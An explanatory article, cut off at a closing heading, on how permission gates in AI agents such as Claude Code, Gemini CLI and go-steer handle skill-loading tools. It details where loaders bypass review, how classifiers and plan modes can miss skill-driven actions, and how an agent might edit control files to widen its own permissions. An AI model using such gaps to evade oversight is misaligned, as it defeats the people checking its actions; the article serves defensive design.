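# Exempting instruction-loading tools from permission checks in AI agents

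## How an agent's permission gate works, and why loading tools are let through

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls. A tool may read a file, run a shell command, fetch a web page or send a message. The model only writes a request for each call. Before the call runs, a part of the software called the permission gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.

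Few permission gates treat every tool call alike. An agent that asked before opening each file would be close to useless, so developers write exemptions, which are rules or defaults that let a kind of tool call run without the gate's usual decision. These exemptions usually cover reading, and some developers extend them to instruction-loading tools, which return new instructions for the agent. This seems reasonable because such tools also just fetch text, but whether it is justified depends on details that vary considerably between products.

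### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has one of the more fully documented permission gates. Suppose a developer asks it to check that a project still passes its tests. The model replies with a structured request that names the shell tool and the command `npm test`. Before the command runs, according to Anthropic, the request goes through a fixed series of steps, each of which can decide whether to run it or pass the request to the next step.

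The software first runs hooks, which are small programs the developer has registered to inspect calls and which can block them. Deny rules come next and block any matching call, even if a hook approved it. Ask rules then identify calls that need confirmation whatever else applies. After that, the software applies the session's permission mode. One mode approves almost every call that reaches this step, while plan mode lets the agent research and propose changes but not make them. Allow rules follow and let matching calls run.

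If no step has settled the call, a person sees the command and can approve it once, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again about commands of that form. The last choice saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A grant is a standing permission like this, which lets later calls run without asking. When the command runs, its output goes into the model's context, the text the model reads to produce its next step.

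The gate checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one. In an example from Anthropic, a deny rule on the whole `aws` command blocks every such call, even one that matches a more specific allow rule. Other products use a different order. In Docker's *Permissions*, the order is deny, allow, ask, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule.

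Claude Code enforces these rules in ordinary software, outside the model. Instructions in a prompt or a project file affect what the model tries to do, but not what the software permits. The gate exempts file reads inside the working directory and, apart from some special cases, a fixed list of read-only shell commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. A developer can still require a permission prompt for one of those commands by adding an ask rule, because the gate checks ask rules before these exemptions. According to Anthropic, sessions on most paid plans now start in a mode where a classifier model, rather than a person, decides most permission prompts.

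### How skills and tools load in stages

The best-known instruction-loading tools load skills. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

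Skills load in stages because an agent's context is limited. An agent with twenty skills would waste many tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, if it kept the full instructions for all of them in context. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, the agent starts a session with only the name and description of each skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the body of that skill's SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It uses templates, reference documents and scripts only when the instructions call for them. The agent can run a script through the shell without loading its code, so that only the output enters the context.

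The model itself judges whether a skill fits the request by reading the skill's description. Li and colleagues point out that the skill's author writes that description and so influences when the skill loads.

There are two common ways to fetch a skill's instructions, and the choice affects what a permission gate can do. In the simpler one, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. The gate can distinguish this from other file reads only by its path. Loading then inherits any exemption that file reads already have, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should. In the other, the developer supplies a dedicated tool that takes a skill's name and returns its text. Because this tool has its own name, the gate can have a rule for it. *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers from Agent Skills, lists among the advantages of a dedicated tool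 that it can enforce permissions or ask for the user's consent.

Tool search likewise loads tool definitions only when the model needs them. Each definition gives a tool's name, describes what it does and explains its arguments. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a typical setup that connects an agent to five outside services uses about 55,000 tokens on definitions before any work begins, and the model gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. With tool search, the model sends a query and gets up to five matching definitions by default, which typically cuts the tokens used on definitions by over 85 percent. Anthropic says the definitions then stay available for later turns until the software condenses that part of the conversation.

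Skill loaders and tool search are both meta-tools, tools that change what the agent knows how to do or which tools it has. They change different things, though. In Anthropic's version of tool search, the developer must have supplied every tool's full definition in advance, so a search reveals tools already on the list and cannot add one. What it does add to the context is descriptive text, and whoever wrote the tool wrote that text. (Under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard by which agents connect to servers that offer tools, such descriptions can arrive without any tool call.)

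### The case for letting the loader through

A loader changes no files. An early version of *Agent Skills*, the documentation for skills in Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, states under the heading of security that the component that supplies skills "reads only static content from the filesystem". If a gate exists to stop an agent from deleting, sending or spending things, asking someone to approve a call that does none of these seems a poor use of their attention.

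Agents also load instructions often, sometimes several times in a single task. Agent Skills advises developers to add skill folders to the gate's list of permitted locations, because otherwise every reference to a bundled file opens a permission dialog and interrupts the work. Someone who has approved nine harmless loads has little reason to read the next prompts closely, even if one of them is about something important. Users approve most prompts anyway, and they may make better decisions if they see fewer.

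Skills are useful, too, so a gate that gets in their way has a price. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. (Skills that the agents had written for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points, so the benefit belongs to curated skills.)

The last argument is the strongest. It holds that bad instructions in a skill can only do harm if the agent acts on them, and the gate still checks those actions, so the loading call doesn't need its own check. This is a good argument if the gate does check the later actions and loading the skill hasn't changed that check. Much of the discussion of individual cases below depends on whether those two conditions hold.

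Microsoft's documents differ on whether loading a skill needs approval. A later version of Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes an option to require human approval for running a skill's scripts, but not for loading its text. In Microsoft's *What's New in Agent Skills* (2026), a post on the Python version of the same toolkit, loading a skill, reading its files and running its scripts all require approval by default. A developer can exempt the read-only tools by choosing to have them approved automatically.

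### Why a loader differs from an ordinary read

When an agent opens a bug report, it should treat the contents as information. If the report includes a line telling the agent to do something unrelated, the agent should disregard it, because the user did not write it. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user had written it. Ordinary reads carry this risk, and developers train models and build filters to reduce it.

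A skill, by contrast, consists of instructions, and the agent works properly only if the model obeys them. According to Google's *Agent Skills*, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, tells the model to prioritize a skill's guidance "within reason", and this priority lasts for the rest of the session. The Agent Skills guide describes skill text as "durable behavioral guidance" and recommends protecting it when the software trims older parts of a long conversation. An ordinary file's contents are removed from the context sooner.

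Li and colleagues compare this with databases. A well-built database query sends the command and the user's data through separate channels, so the database cannot run the data as a command. With a skill, the author's legitimate instructions, any hostile instructions and the material the skill works on all reach the model through one channel as natural language, so the software has no structural basis for refusing only some of it. A filter that removed instructions from tool results would also remove the skill.

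They go further and argue that a loaded skill has operator-level authority, roughly that of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user arrives. This seems right for names and descriptions, which many products do put in the system prompt. It is less clear for the skill's body, which Gemini CLI adds to the conversation history and other products deliver as a tool result. The body's authority then depends on the model and the surrounding software, and Li and colleagues note that models behave differently when a skill and a user conflict.

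A gate can therefore apply two kinds of check. A loading check determines whether instructions may enter the agent's context. An action check determines whether a later call that those instructions may have prompted, such as a shell command, may run. Google Cloud gives an example of each. One policy refuses to load an email-sending skill after the agent has read untrusted web pages, and another lets the agent install only packages on an approved list.

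Neither check can fully replace the other. A reviewer can read a skill before it loads, but cannot foresee everything a model will do with it across all the requests users might make. An action check judges a specific call, but usually has little evidence of what prompted it, and tends to pass calls that would be normal for the task. It also misses harm that needs no further call, such as when a skill slants the agent's written answer. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish tools, which are governed by per-tool permissions, from skills, which are governed by trust levels, isolation and provenance (where the skill came from). An exempted loader is governed like a tool, but more leniently.

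### Four questions to put to every case

The following questions come from no published standard. They serve here as a common frame for products that otherwise have little vocabulary in common.

1. Does loading do anything besides add text? In Gemini CLI, activating a skill also gives the agent permission to read the skill's folder. In the agent platform of the software company Solace, loading a skill makes its bundled tools callable. "Read-only" is not an accurate label for a call like that.

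2. Does the loaded text bring grants? The skill format has an optional, experimental field, `allowed-tools`, that lists tools "pre-approved to run". The specification does not oblige software to do anything in particular with it. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not read it, so the same file can carry a grant in one place and none in another.

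3. Is the loaded text the text that was reviewed? Approval usually attaches to a skill's name, and a later edit inherits it. Names can also collide: by convention, a skill in the current project overrides a personal skill of the same name, so a newly downloaded project can replace instructions the user had read. The Agent Skills guide suggests loading project skills only from folders that the user has marked as trusted. Pinning, which fixes an installed skill to one reviewed version so that a changed version is noticed, deals with later edits.

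4. Are later actions judged independently of it? Rules that the software enforces outside the model are a good start. They help less if the session's mode approves nearly everything, or if the skill's own grant answers the question the gate would have asked. Scripts are awkward as well, because the gate judges the command that starts a script and generally not what the script goes on to do. Anthropic recommends a sandbox, an enclosure that the operating system enforces, for limits that must hold there.

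### A release-notes skill

A software team might keep a skill called `release-notes` in its repository. The skill contains instructions to list the changes since the last release, sort them into features and fixes, and write them into the changelog using a template in the same folder. When a developer asks for the notes for version 2.4, the model matches the request to the skill's description, and the agent loads the skill.

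If an agent's loader only returns the file, loading adds only text. Gemini CLI would also allow the agent to read the folder, but this is not a concern because the folder holds only the instructions and the template.

Grants need more thought because they can cover more than a skill needs. Suppose the author puts `Bash(git:*)` in the `allowed-tools` field so that the agent can read the project's history without interruptions. The specification uses this pattern in its example. In Claude Code's rule syntax, it matches every `git` command, including `git push`, which publishes changes to a shared server. The skill only needs to read the history, and Claude Code already runs read-only `git` commands without a prompt, so the author could leave the field out.

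The team reviewed the instructions in March, when a colleague first added them. In May someone reordered the headings. The agent loads the May version because it reads whatever file is currently in the folder. This edit was harmless, but without pinning, the agent would have loaded any other edit the same way.

Without the broad grant, and with Claude Code set to ask a person, it reads the history without a prompt but requests approval before writing to the changelog or publishing. Exempting the loading call has then removed very little protection. With the grant, an attempt to publish would go through without a prompt unless a deny or ask rule covered it, and the loading call was the only earlier point at which a gate could have prompted someone about publishing.

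## Two planning modes that let skills load: Gemini CLI and go-steer

Exempting a skill loader from permission checks is probably easiest to justify while an agent is planning, because it seems the agent can't act on new instructions until a person has read the plan. Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source project go-steer both exempt skill loading from their planning restrictions, but the effects differ. In Gemini CLI, the user most likely gets no prompt when a skill loads, while go-steer's exemption only lets the agent load a skill before it has written a plan.

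Gemini CLI is still in use, although Google has moved many individual users away from it. According to a notice on Gemini CLI's *Activate skill tool (`activate_skill`)*, Antigravity CLI replaced it for unpaid and Google One users on June 18, 2026, and Google has not optimized Gemini CLI for the newer Gemini 4 Argon model. Organizations with Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licenses and holders of paid API keys keep their access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Gemini CLI still had weekly releases in October, when Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* covered version 0.64.0 and found that it also ran with a free API key.

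### Rules, priorities and modes in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI's gate is called the policy engine. Each of its rules has conditions (such as a tool's name, its arguments or the current mode), a decision and a priority. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, the engine applies the decision of the highest-priority rule that matches a call. The decision `allow` runs the call "automatically without user interaction", `deny` blocks it, and `ask_user` prompts the user. When Gemini CLI runs without a person at the terminal, `ask_user` counts as `deny`.

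Priorities come in tiers, so that users can override the rules that ship with the product. A rule's author picks a number from 0 to 999, and the engine computes:

final priority = tier base + (rule priority / 1000)

The base is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 4 for the user's own rules and 5 for an administrator's. A built-in rule with priority 70 therefore has a final priority of 1.070, and any user rule takes precedence over it. Tier 3, for project rules, currently has no effect. However, other project files have been able to change Gemini CLI's gate, according to a published security advisory.

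A rule can also apply only in certain modes. The modes, from strictest to most permissive, are plan, default, autoEdit and yolo. In default mode, Gemini CLI asks before most writes. In autoEdit it approves some edits without asking, and in yolo it approves every tool. When a user answers a prompt with "Allow for all future sessions", the engine saves a grant for the current mode and every more permissive one. A grant made in default mode therefore doesn't apply in plan mode, but one made in plan mode applies in every mode, because Gemini CLI treats approval in plan mode as a deliberate choice to trust the tool globally.

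### What plan mode permits

Gemini CLI's *Plan Mode* starts from a rule that denies every tool, then makes exceptions for reading and searching files, searching the web, asking the user questions, running two research subagents (helper agents with a narrower job) and writing Markdown files in the plans folder. The agent may also fetch web pages with the user's explicit confirmation. MCP tools labeled read-only are available too, and require confirmation by default.

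The list also includes `activate_skill`, the tool that loads a skill, with a comment that it loads instructions and resources "in a read-only manner". Adib234 (2026) proposed this in pull request 18817, *feat(plan): allow skills to be enabled in plan mode*, which was merged into Gemini CLI's main code on February 11, 2026. The stated purpose was to let the agent use expert guidance during research while keeping any scripts that came with a skill blocked.

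The plan mode rules already had a catch-all `deny` with priority 60 and an `allow` with priority 70 for a list of read and search tools. Adib234 added `activate_skill` to that list. A request to load a skill now matches both rules, and the `allow` wins because it has higher priority. A shell command matches only the catch-all, so the engine refuses it with a new message explaining that plan mode blocks scripts, including those from skills.

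Gemini CLI's test for the change sets up a policy engine in plan mode and sends it two calls, one to `activate_skill` and one to run the harmless shell command `ls`. The engine allows the first and denies the second, which is useful evidence that a skill's scripts cannot run through the shell while the agent plans. The evidence is narrow because the test uses its own copies of the two rules instead of reading the file that ships with the product, and it doesn't examine how a skill's text affects what the agent does next.

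### Whether plan mode asks before loading a skill

The documentation is inconsistent on this point. Gemini CLI's *Managing Agent Skills* requires the agent to ask for permission every time it activates a skill. Another Google page describes the prompt, which shows the skill's name, its purpose and the folder the agent will be able to read. Neither page makes an exception for plan mode.

But the plan mode rule gives `activate_skill` the decision `allow`, which the policy engine defines as requiring no user interaction. A bug from the following month makes it unlikely that the tool still prompts the user through the separate confirmation step that some Gemini CLI tools have. In *fix(core): handle policy ALLOW for exit_plan_mode*, backnotprop (2026) explained that the tool that ends plan mode was failing whenever a user's policy allowed it. The scheduler, which runs tool calls, skips the confirmation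 phase entirely when the policy decision is `allow`, so the tool never received the approval it needed from that phase. The fix let the tool proceed without that approval, and the scheduler continued to skip the phase.

Plan mode loads skills without asking the user if the scheduler handles `activate_skill` the same way, and nothing in backnotprop's account suggests that the skipped confirmation was specific to one tool. The list of permitted tools is consistent with this, since it marks web fetching as needing confirmation but not skills. The general promise of a confirmation prompt isn't a reliable guide to current behavior, because skills that a user starts with a typed command already load without one.

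The evidence is still indirect. It consists of a rule from February and an account of the scheduler from March, and a later change to the rule or the scheduler could have brought the prompt back. A user who wants a prompt can write a rule for `activate_skill` with the decision `ask_user`, limited to plan mode, and it will outrank the built-in rule. In a run with no person present, the same rule would stop skills from loading in plan mode.

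### Typed commands as consent

On March 10, 2026, Gemini CLI merged pull request 21758 into its main branch, removing the permission prompt for skills that users start themselves. *feat(cli): enable skill activation via slash commands* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) gave each available skill its own command, so typing `/release-notes` loads the skill of that name. Anything the user types after the command goes to the model as the next request.

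Gemini CLI marks such a call as started by the user's side of the software rather than by the model. For marked calls, the policy engine changes an `ask_user` decision to `allow` but leaves a `deny` in place, so an administrator's block on the skill loader still holds. NTaylorMullen's *feat: invoke Agent Skills via slash commands*, an issue written afterwards to document the change, calls the typed command "implicit user consent". The reasons it gives are that users wanted a faster way to start a particular skill and that the prompt was friction for experienced users.

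This seems right as far as the choice of skill goes. The prompt normally lets the user catch a bad choice by the model, and a user who types the skill's name has already chosen it.

However, the prompt also shows which folder the skill comes from, and the typed command does not. A project's skill overrides a personal one of the same name, so a developer who types `/release-notes` in an unfamiliar repository may expect their own skill and get the repository's. Seeing the folder's path in the prompt would have given them a chance to notice. Gemini CLI could probably keep most of the convenience by asking only when a project skill and a personal skill share a name.

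### go-steer's rule that a plan comes first

go-steer publishes two related packages in the programming language Go. The older one, core-agent, is a general-purpose agent. The other, mast, reuses core-agent's gate for agents that look after computer clusters. The fullest account of the gate is in go-steer's documentation for mast 0.4.0, from August 17, 2026. The latest version of mast no longer contains this package, so some details may have changed.

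The gate has a mode called `plan`, which is stricter than Gemini CLI's. It blocks every call that reaches the gate until the operator, the person running the agent, switches to another mode. The exemption for skills belongs to a separate option, the plan-first rule. With this option on, the agent must first use a tool named `record_plan` to write down what it intends to do. Until it does, the gate refuses file changes, shell commands, the starting of subagents, MCP tools and anything else not listed in a table called `planExemptTools`. The table includes reading tools so that the agent can do its research, and `record_plan` because the agent could otherwise never satisfy the rule.

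This design is fairly careful because any new tool falls under the rule until a developer exempts it, and the rule applies in every mode. Even in yolo mode, which approves nearly everything, the agent has to record a plan before it can change anything. The mode's usual behavior then resumes. An operator who rejects the plan can type `/replan`, which restores the restriction until the agent records another plan.

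Recording a plan is a weaker condition than getting one approved, though. The agent lifts the restriction itself by calling `record_plan`, and the rule doesn't require a person to accept the plan. In yolo mode, an operator who wanted to object would have to read the plan and respond before the agent had done much of the work.

go-steer's exemption lets skills load without a plan, but the rest of the gate still applies to them. In the default mode, `ask`, the gate prompts the user about every call that no allow rule covers. The default allow rules cover shell commands for inspecting files and the system, and an optional set adds file reads. Neither set includes skills, so a user in this mode should still see a prompt when the agent loads a skill before planning. Gemini CLI's rule, by contrast, fully determines whether the call runs.

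### Why web fetching left the table and skills stayed

go-steer's exemption table once included `fetch_url`, which retrieves web pages. After issue 385 in core-agent raised the matter, go-steer removed the tool from core-agent's table on July 27, 2026, under issue 465, and mast's table no longer has it either. The recorded objection is that the rule was "exempting network egress", meaning traffic that leaves the machine. Requesting a web page always sends something out, if only the page's address, and an address can contain information from the user's files. An agent that could fetch pages before recording a plan could therefore affect the outside world during what was supposed to be research.

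Skill tools kept their exemption. The same entry calls them "the read-only skill namespace" and refers to a comment in the source file `gate.go` for the reasoning. The objection to `fetch_url` doesn't apply to them, because reading a skill from the local disk sends nothing out.

A test based on how the result affects the model would give a different answer, since the model is meant to obey a skill's text but not a web page's. Gemini CLI works in much the same way, requiring confirmation for web fetching in plan mode but apparently not for skills. Both projects are stricter about the tool whose output has less authority over the agent. This is defensible if the user trusts the source of every installed skill, but neither exemption depends on the source.

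### Grants, control files and a mistaken note

The exemption's drawbacks depend partly on how much a single approval covers. According to go-steer's documentation for core-agent 1.8.0, from May 2026, the gate looked up all skill calls under one namespace, `skill`, and MCP calls under another. When prompted, a user could allow every call to a tool for the rest of the session. According to go-steer's guide to permissions in core-agent, this approval applied whatever the call's arguments were. Because the gate treated the whole namespace as one tool, a user who approved one skill tool in this way approved all of them.

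Issue 379 dealt with this. A newer check records the grant under both the namespace and the tool's name, so it covers only the tool the user saw in the prompt. How much this narrows the grant depends on how a developer divides up the skill tools. The guide's pattern for one particular skill, `skill:jira-triage`, suggests that each skill has its own tool, in which case the grant now covers one skill. If a single loader instead takes the skill's name as an argument, a session grant for the loader still covers every skill, because the grant ignores arguments.

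Another change protects control files, which determine what the agent may do. The documentation names two, one for the agent's configuration, including its permission rules, and one for its list of MCP servers. An agent that could edit these could give itself new permissions or tools. Under issue 378, a person must explicitly approve any write to either file at the time of the write. No mode, allow rule or earlier grant can replace that approval, and the gate refuses the write if nobody is available to ask. This blocks one way a loaded skill could lead to wider permissions. Neither file is a skill file, but a developer can add other paths to the protected list. The protection has little effect in mast 0.4.0 because mast has no file tools of its own.

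For a time, a note in mast's documentation described the whole permission package as inactive and protecting nothing in mast. This stopped being true in version 0.3, when mast began sending every call that would change something through the gate, and so through the plan-first rule and the exemption table. Nobody updated the note until a review on August 17, 2026, after which the documentation described the table as "live policy, not a dormant table". Understating mast's protections is less dangerous than overstating them, but a developer who believed the note would have had no reason to examine the exemptions or take much care when adding one.

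### The four questions applied to both

Loading a skill in Gemini CLI opens the skill's folder to the agent and may also add tools. According to Gemini CLI's page on the loader, activation "can grant the agent access to new, task-specific tools". The page does not specify how those tools are added, and plan mode's catch-all rule should block any that lack their own exception. Gemini CLI's *Tools reference* lists `activate_skill` under "Other" and `read_file` under "Read", while the plan mode policy lists both under the same heading for read-only tools. go-steer doesn't document any comparable side effect of loading.

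Neither project describes a way for a skill's text to pre-approve tools, so the grants to worry about are the ones users give while a skill is active. Suppose a skill in Gemini CLI leads the agent to fetch several web pages in plan mode, and the user, tired of the prompts, allows fetching for all future sessions. That grant now applies in every mode, even though the user gave it in what the documentation calls a read-only environment, where approving it may have seemed least risky. The same grant given in default mode would not have applied in plan mode.

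Gemini CLI and go-steer are about equally weak at ensuring that the loaded text is the text someone reviewed. Gemini CLI asks the user to confirm the source when installing a skill from a remote address, and its later prompts identify the skill by name, purpose and folder. go-steer's patterns identify a skill by name. None of these would reveal an edit to the skill's instructions. Gemini CLI's `/skills reload` command also picks up modified skills mid-session, which is convenient for someone writing a skill but means that a user who read it earlier can't assume the text is unchanged.

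The programs differ most in how they check later actions, and mast is the strictest. In every mode, its gate either refuses a call that would change something or requires approval from an operator, who can only allow that one call or deny it. An identical call a minute later needs a new approval. If an interface returns a broader answer, such as permission for the rest of the session, the gate rejects it instead of treating it as approval for the one call. An unchecked skill can therefore do relatively little harm without a person first seeing a specific request. This protection depends on mast correctly recognizing which calls change something, because calls it classes as reads never reach this check.

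core-agent relies on its modes. In `ask` the user sees most later actions. In yolo, once the agent has recorded a plan, what remains is any deny rules the user has written and a built-in list of forbidden shell commands, which go-steer itself describes as easy to evade and no security boundary.

The mode Gemini CLI switches to after planning depends on whether a user is present. In an interactive session, the user reviews the plan and chooses either default or autoEdit mode. In default mode, shell commands still prompt for approval. In a non-interactive run, such as an automated job on a server, the policy engine automatically approves the tools for entering and leaving plan mode. Gemini CLI then switches to yolo mode to carry out the plan, so that the job doesn't stall waiting for approvals.

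In an unattended run in default mode, a skill that requires the user's consent should fail to load, because `ask_user` then counts as `deny`. In plan mode, the `allow` rule lets the same skill load. Its guidance lasts for the rest of the session, which may continue in a mode that approves everything. For unattended runs, the mode that Gemini CLI presents as the safest is therefore the one that lets unreviewed instructions lead to unreviewed actions. Anyone running such jobs with unread skills would do well to deny `activate_skill` in plan mode or limit later actions with a sandbox.

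### Whether loading is read-only when the text shapes the plan

Loading a skill is "read-only" in the sense that it changes nothing on disk, and in Gemini CLI the agent can't run the skill's scripts through the shell until it leaves plan mode. But skills are loaded at this stage to influence what the agent proposes. The documentation accompanying Adib234's change described skills as guiding "the research and design phases", and the current version adds planning.

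One of the documentation's examples is a database migration skill that ensures a plan includes data safety checks and a way to roll back. Suppose a team's copy of such a skill includes an outdated statement that the hosting service backs up the database before every migration. The agent loads the skill, examines the database code and writes a sensible plan with no backup step. Nothing outside the plans folder has changed. The user reads the plan, finds every step reasonable and approves it. Gemini CLI then asks for approval of the individual commands, and each one matches the plan. These checks miss the error because the people and rules involved compare each action with a plan that the skill shaped.

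Planning may still be the best time to load a skill, because the agent can't yet act and a person can read the resulting plan before anything happens. In Gemini CLI, the agent discusses its approach with the user before it drafts the plan, and the user can then edit the draft or comment on it. If a skill loads halfway through the implementation, the user gets no such review and sees the skill's influence only one command at a time.

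A user reviewing the plan has a fair chance of noticing a step that a skill added and that doesn't belong. Omissions and slanted comparisons between options are harder to spot because the user may not know what the agent left out. The user also needs to know that a skill was involved. In Gemini CLI, the tool call may be visible earlier in the session, but the documented review step presents only the plan and doesn't list the skills behind it.

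The recorded plan matters less in go-steer because a person need not approve it. A misleading skill can do less harm by shaping the plan when mast prompts the operator about each change separately, showing the call and a summary of its arguments. But in core-agent's yolo mode, the plan may be the only thing a person reads before the work is finished. Both projects could easily improve this by attaching to each plan the names of the skills the agent had loaded and the folders they came from. Someone reading the migration plan could then open the skill and find the outdated sentence about backups.

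## Claude Code: which calls skip review, and what a skill can pre-approve

Gemini CLI and go-steer both list their skill loaders among the tools that planning doesn't restrict. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person, has no comparable entry. Anthropic's fairly detailed account of which calls the classifier reviews doesn't mention the tool that loads skills. It is clearer how a skill affects permission checks once it has loaded, because its file can approve tools in advance.

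Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. Anthropic says interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode by default, on every plan, since version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026, revised November 12) adds that scripted runs still start in Manual mode, which prompts a person before most edits, shell commands and network requests.

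Anthropic built auto mode to counter the prompt fatigue described earlier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Prompts therefore rarely stop anything, but the figure doesn't show how often users approve without paying attention. Most requests are presumably harmless, so careful users would approve most of them too. Comparing a classifier with a person would also require knowing how many dangerous requests people approve.

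### The order of decisions in auto mode

Claude Code puts each call through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that applies. The deny, ask and allow rules come first, so a call that an allow rule permits runs without reaching the classifier.

Writes to protected paths go to the classifier even if a rule allows them. These paths include `.claude`, the folder where a project keeps its settings and skills. Anthropic exempts some files in that folder, such as saved plans, but its examples don't include skills, so an agent that tries to write a new skill should face a review. This is sensible because later sessions would load the skill as instructions.

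If no rule settles the call, Claude Code approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory. Anthropic leaves these edits unreviewed because users can inspect them later through version control. In interactive sessions, Claude Code prompts the user the first time the agent uses a file tool to read outside the working directory.

Nearly all other calls go to the classifier, including most shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools and subagent launches. If the classifier blocks a call, the model receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

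In auto mode, an agent could follow the `release-notes` skill described earlier without prompting anyone, even if the skill has no grants of its own. Reading the project's history passes as read-only, and updating the changelog passes as an edit in the working directory. Publishing the change with `git push` goes to the classifier, but the default rules allow pushes to any branch of the current repository, including the main one, unless the content looks sensitive. A team that wants a prompt before publishing can add an ask rule for `git push`.

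Calls can also skip individual review in Code Mode, where the model writes a program that calls tools and the classifier reviews the program once instead of each call inside it. Users can also install mods, code that runs inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a call that a mod approves in auto mode usually runs without a classifier check. If a session has no centrally managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can even approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

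### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups such as file reads and searches) and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Claude Code withholds the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a web page or file can't influence the classifier directly. It also withholds the agent's prose, which might otherwise persuade the classifier that a risky action was fine.

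When Anthropic tried adding the model's prose and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Showing it only tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if an agent cancels a computing job by name, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

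A separate filter, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent. The agent still receives the text, so the probe helps only if the agent heeds the warning.

According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill's text enters the conversation as a single message and stays there across later turns, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the classifier receives that message. If Claude Code withholds it, a bad skill's author can't use it to persuade the classifier, but the classifier also can't tell that a skill, rather than the user, prompted an action. If Claude Code counts it among the user's messages, the classifier could mistake the skill author's words for evidence of what the user authorized.

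Withholding the text seems safer and fits Anthropic's reasons for withholding tool results. But the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, which a repository can supply, so Anthropic hasn't excluded all project instructions. The published description also covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends to a classifier, while Anthropic's servers now do much of the reviewing and may use different inputs.

### Where a skill-loading call falls

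Claude Code loads skills through a dedicated tool, `Skill`. In Anthropic's list of tools as of September 2026, `Skill` requires permission in Manual mode, while reading files and searching for tools do not. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat loading a skill as an ordinary read, at least when a person is approving calls. If the same distinction applies in auto mode, a skill call that matches no rule goes to the classifier.

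This is the most likely reading, but the two modes don't always exempt the same calls. Starting a subagent requires no permission in Manual mode, but in auto mode the classifier reviews the subagent's task. The tool that ends plan mode requires permission in Manual mode, but Anthropic's engineering post lists "plan-mode transitions" among the calls that auto mode always allows. The documentation doesn't specify where `Skill` belongs.

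Even if the classifier does review the call, it can check little more than whether the skill's name and any arguments fit the user's request. It could detect that a deployment skill has nothing to do with fixing a typo, but it couldn't detect a harmful instruction inside a suitably named skill unless Claude Code also supplied the skill's text.

Users can set an ask rule for `Skill`, which should bring up a prompt whenever the model tries to load a skill, including in auto mode. A deny rule can block all skills or particular ones, and an allow rule such as `Skill(commit)` lets one skill load without the classifier. Deny rules match more broadly than allow rules. For example, denying a skill also blocks it under its alias, while an allow rule matches only the skill's own name and the name in the call, so an ambiguous name tends to lead to a refusal or a review.

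A skill's author can also set `disable-model-invocation` so that only the user can decide to load the skill. If the model tries to load it anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. Anthropic recommends this setting for skills with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages.

The model sometimes runs a skill because of its name rather than its description. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code's standing instructions for commits have told the model to run a skill named `verify` or `simplify` before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests, if the user or project has supplied such a skill and the model may load it. A skill that comes with a repository can therefore run routinely because of its name. The built-in `/verify` command can also write a project skill of this kind, recording how to build and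 run the application for later sessions.

### Loading can do more than add text

A Claude Code skill can contain shell commands, so loading one isn't always read-only. Claude Code runs these commands before the model reads the skill, and the model receives their output along with the instructions. In Anthropic's example, a skill for summarizing changes uses a command to insert the current differences between files.

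Commands embedded in a skill never bring up a prompt while the skill loads. Outside auto mode, Claude Code checks them against the permission rules and abandons the load if any command lacks approval. In auto mode, it loads the skill and tells the model to run any unapproved command as an ordinary call, which then goes through the usual checks. In terminal sessions on the user's own machine, Claude Code doesn't run commands embedded in skills that sync from the user's claude.ai account. An organization can turn off embedded commands for most other skills.

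A skill can change the session in several other ways, and the changes last for different lengths of time.

| What the skill supplies | How long it lasts |
| :- | :- |
| Instructions | Later turns, though Claude Code may shorten or drop them when it condenses the conversation |
| Tools approved in advance | Until the user's next message |
| Tools removed from use | Until the user's next message |
| A different model | The rest of the current turn |
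| Hooks, which run at set events | The rest of the session |

Sensibly, a skill's instructions can continue to guide the work after its permissions end, but the agent's actions must then pass the ordinary permission checks.

When Claude Code condenses a conversation, it keeps up to 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, and up to 25,000 in total. Anthropic warns that condensing can also remove a limit the user stated in conversation, such as not to push any code, because the classifier reads such limits from the transcript. A long session could therefore keep a skill's instructions but lose the user's restriction on them. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must hold.

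### What allowed-tools grants

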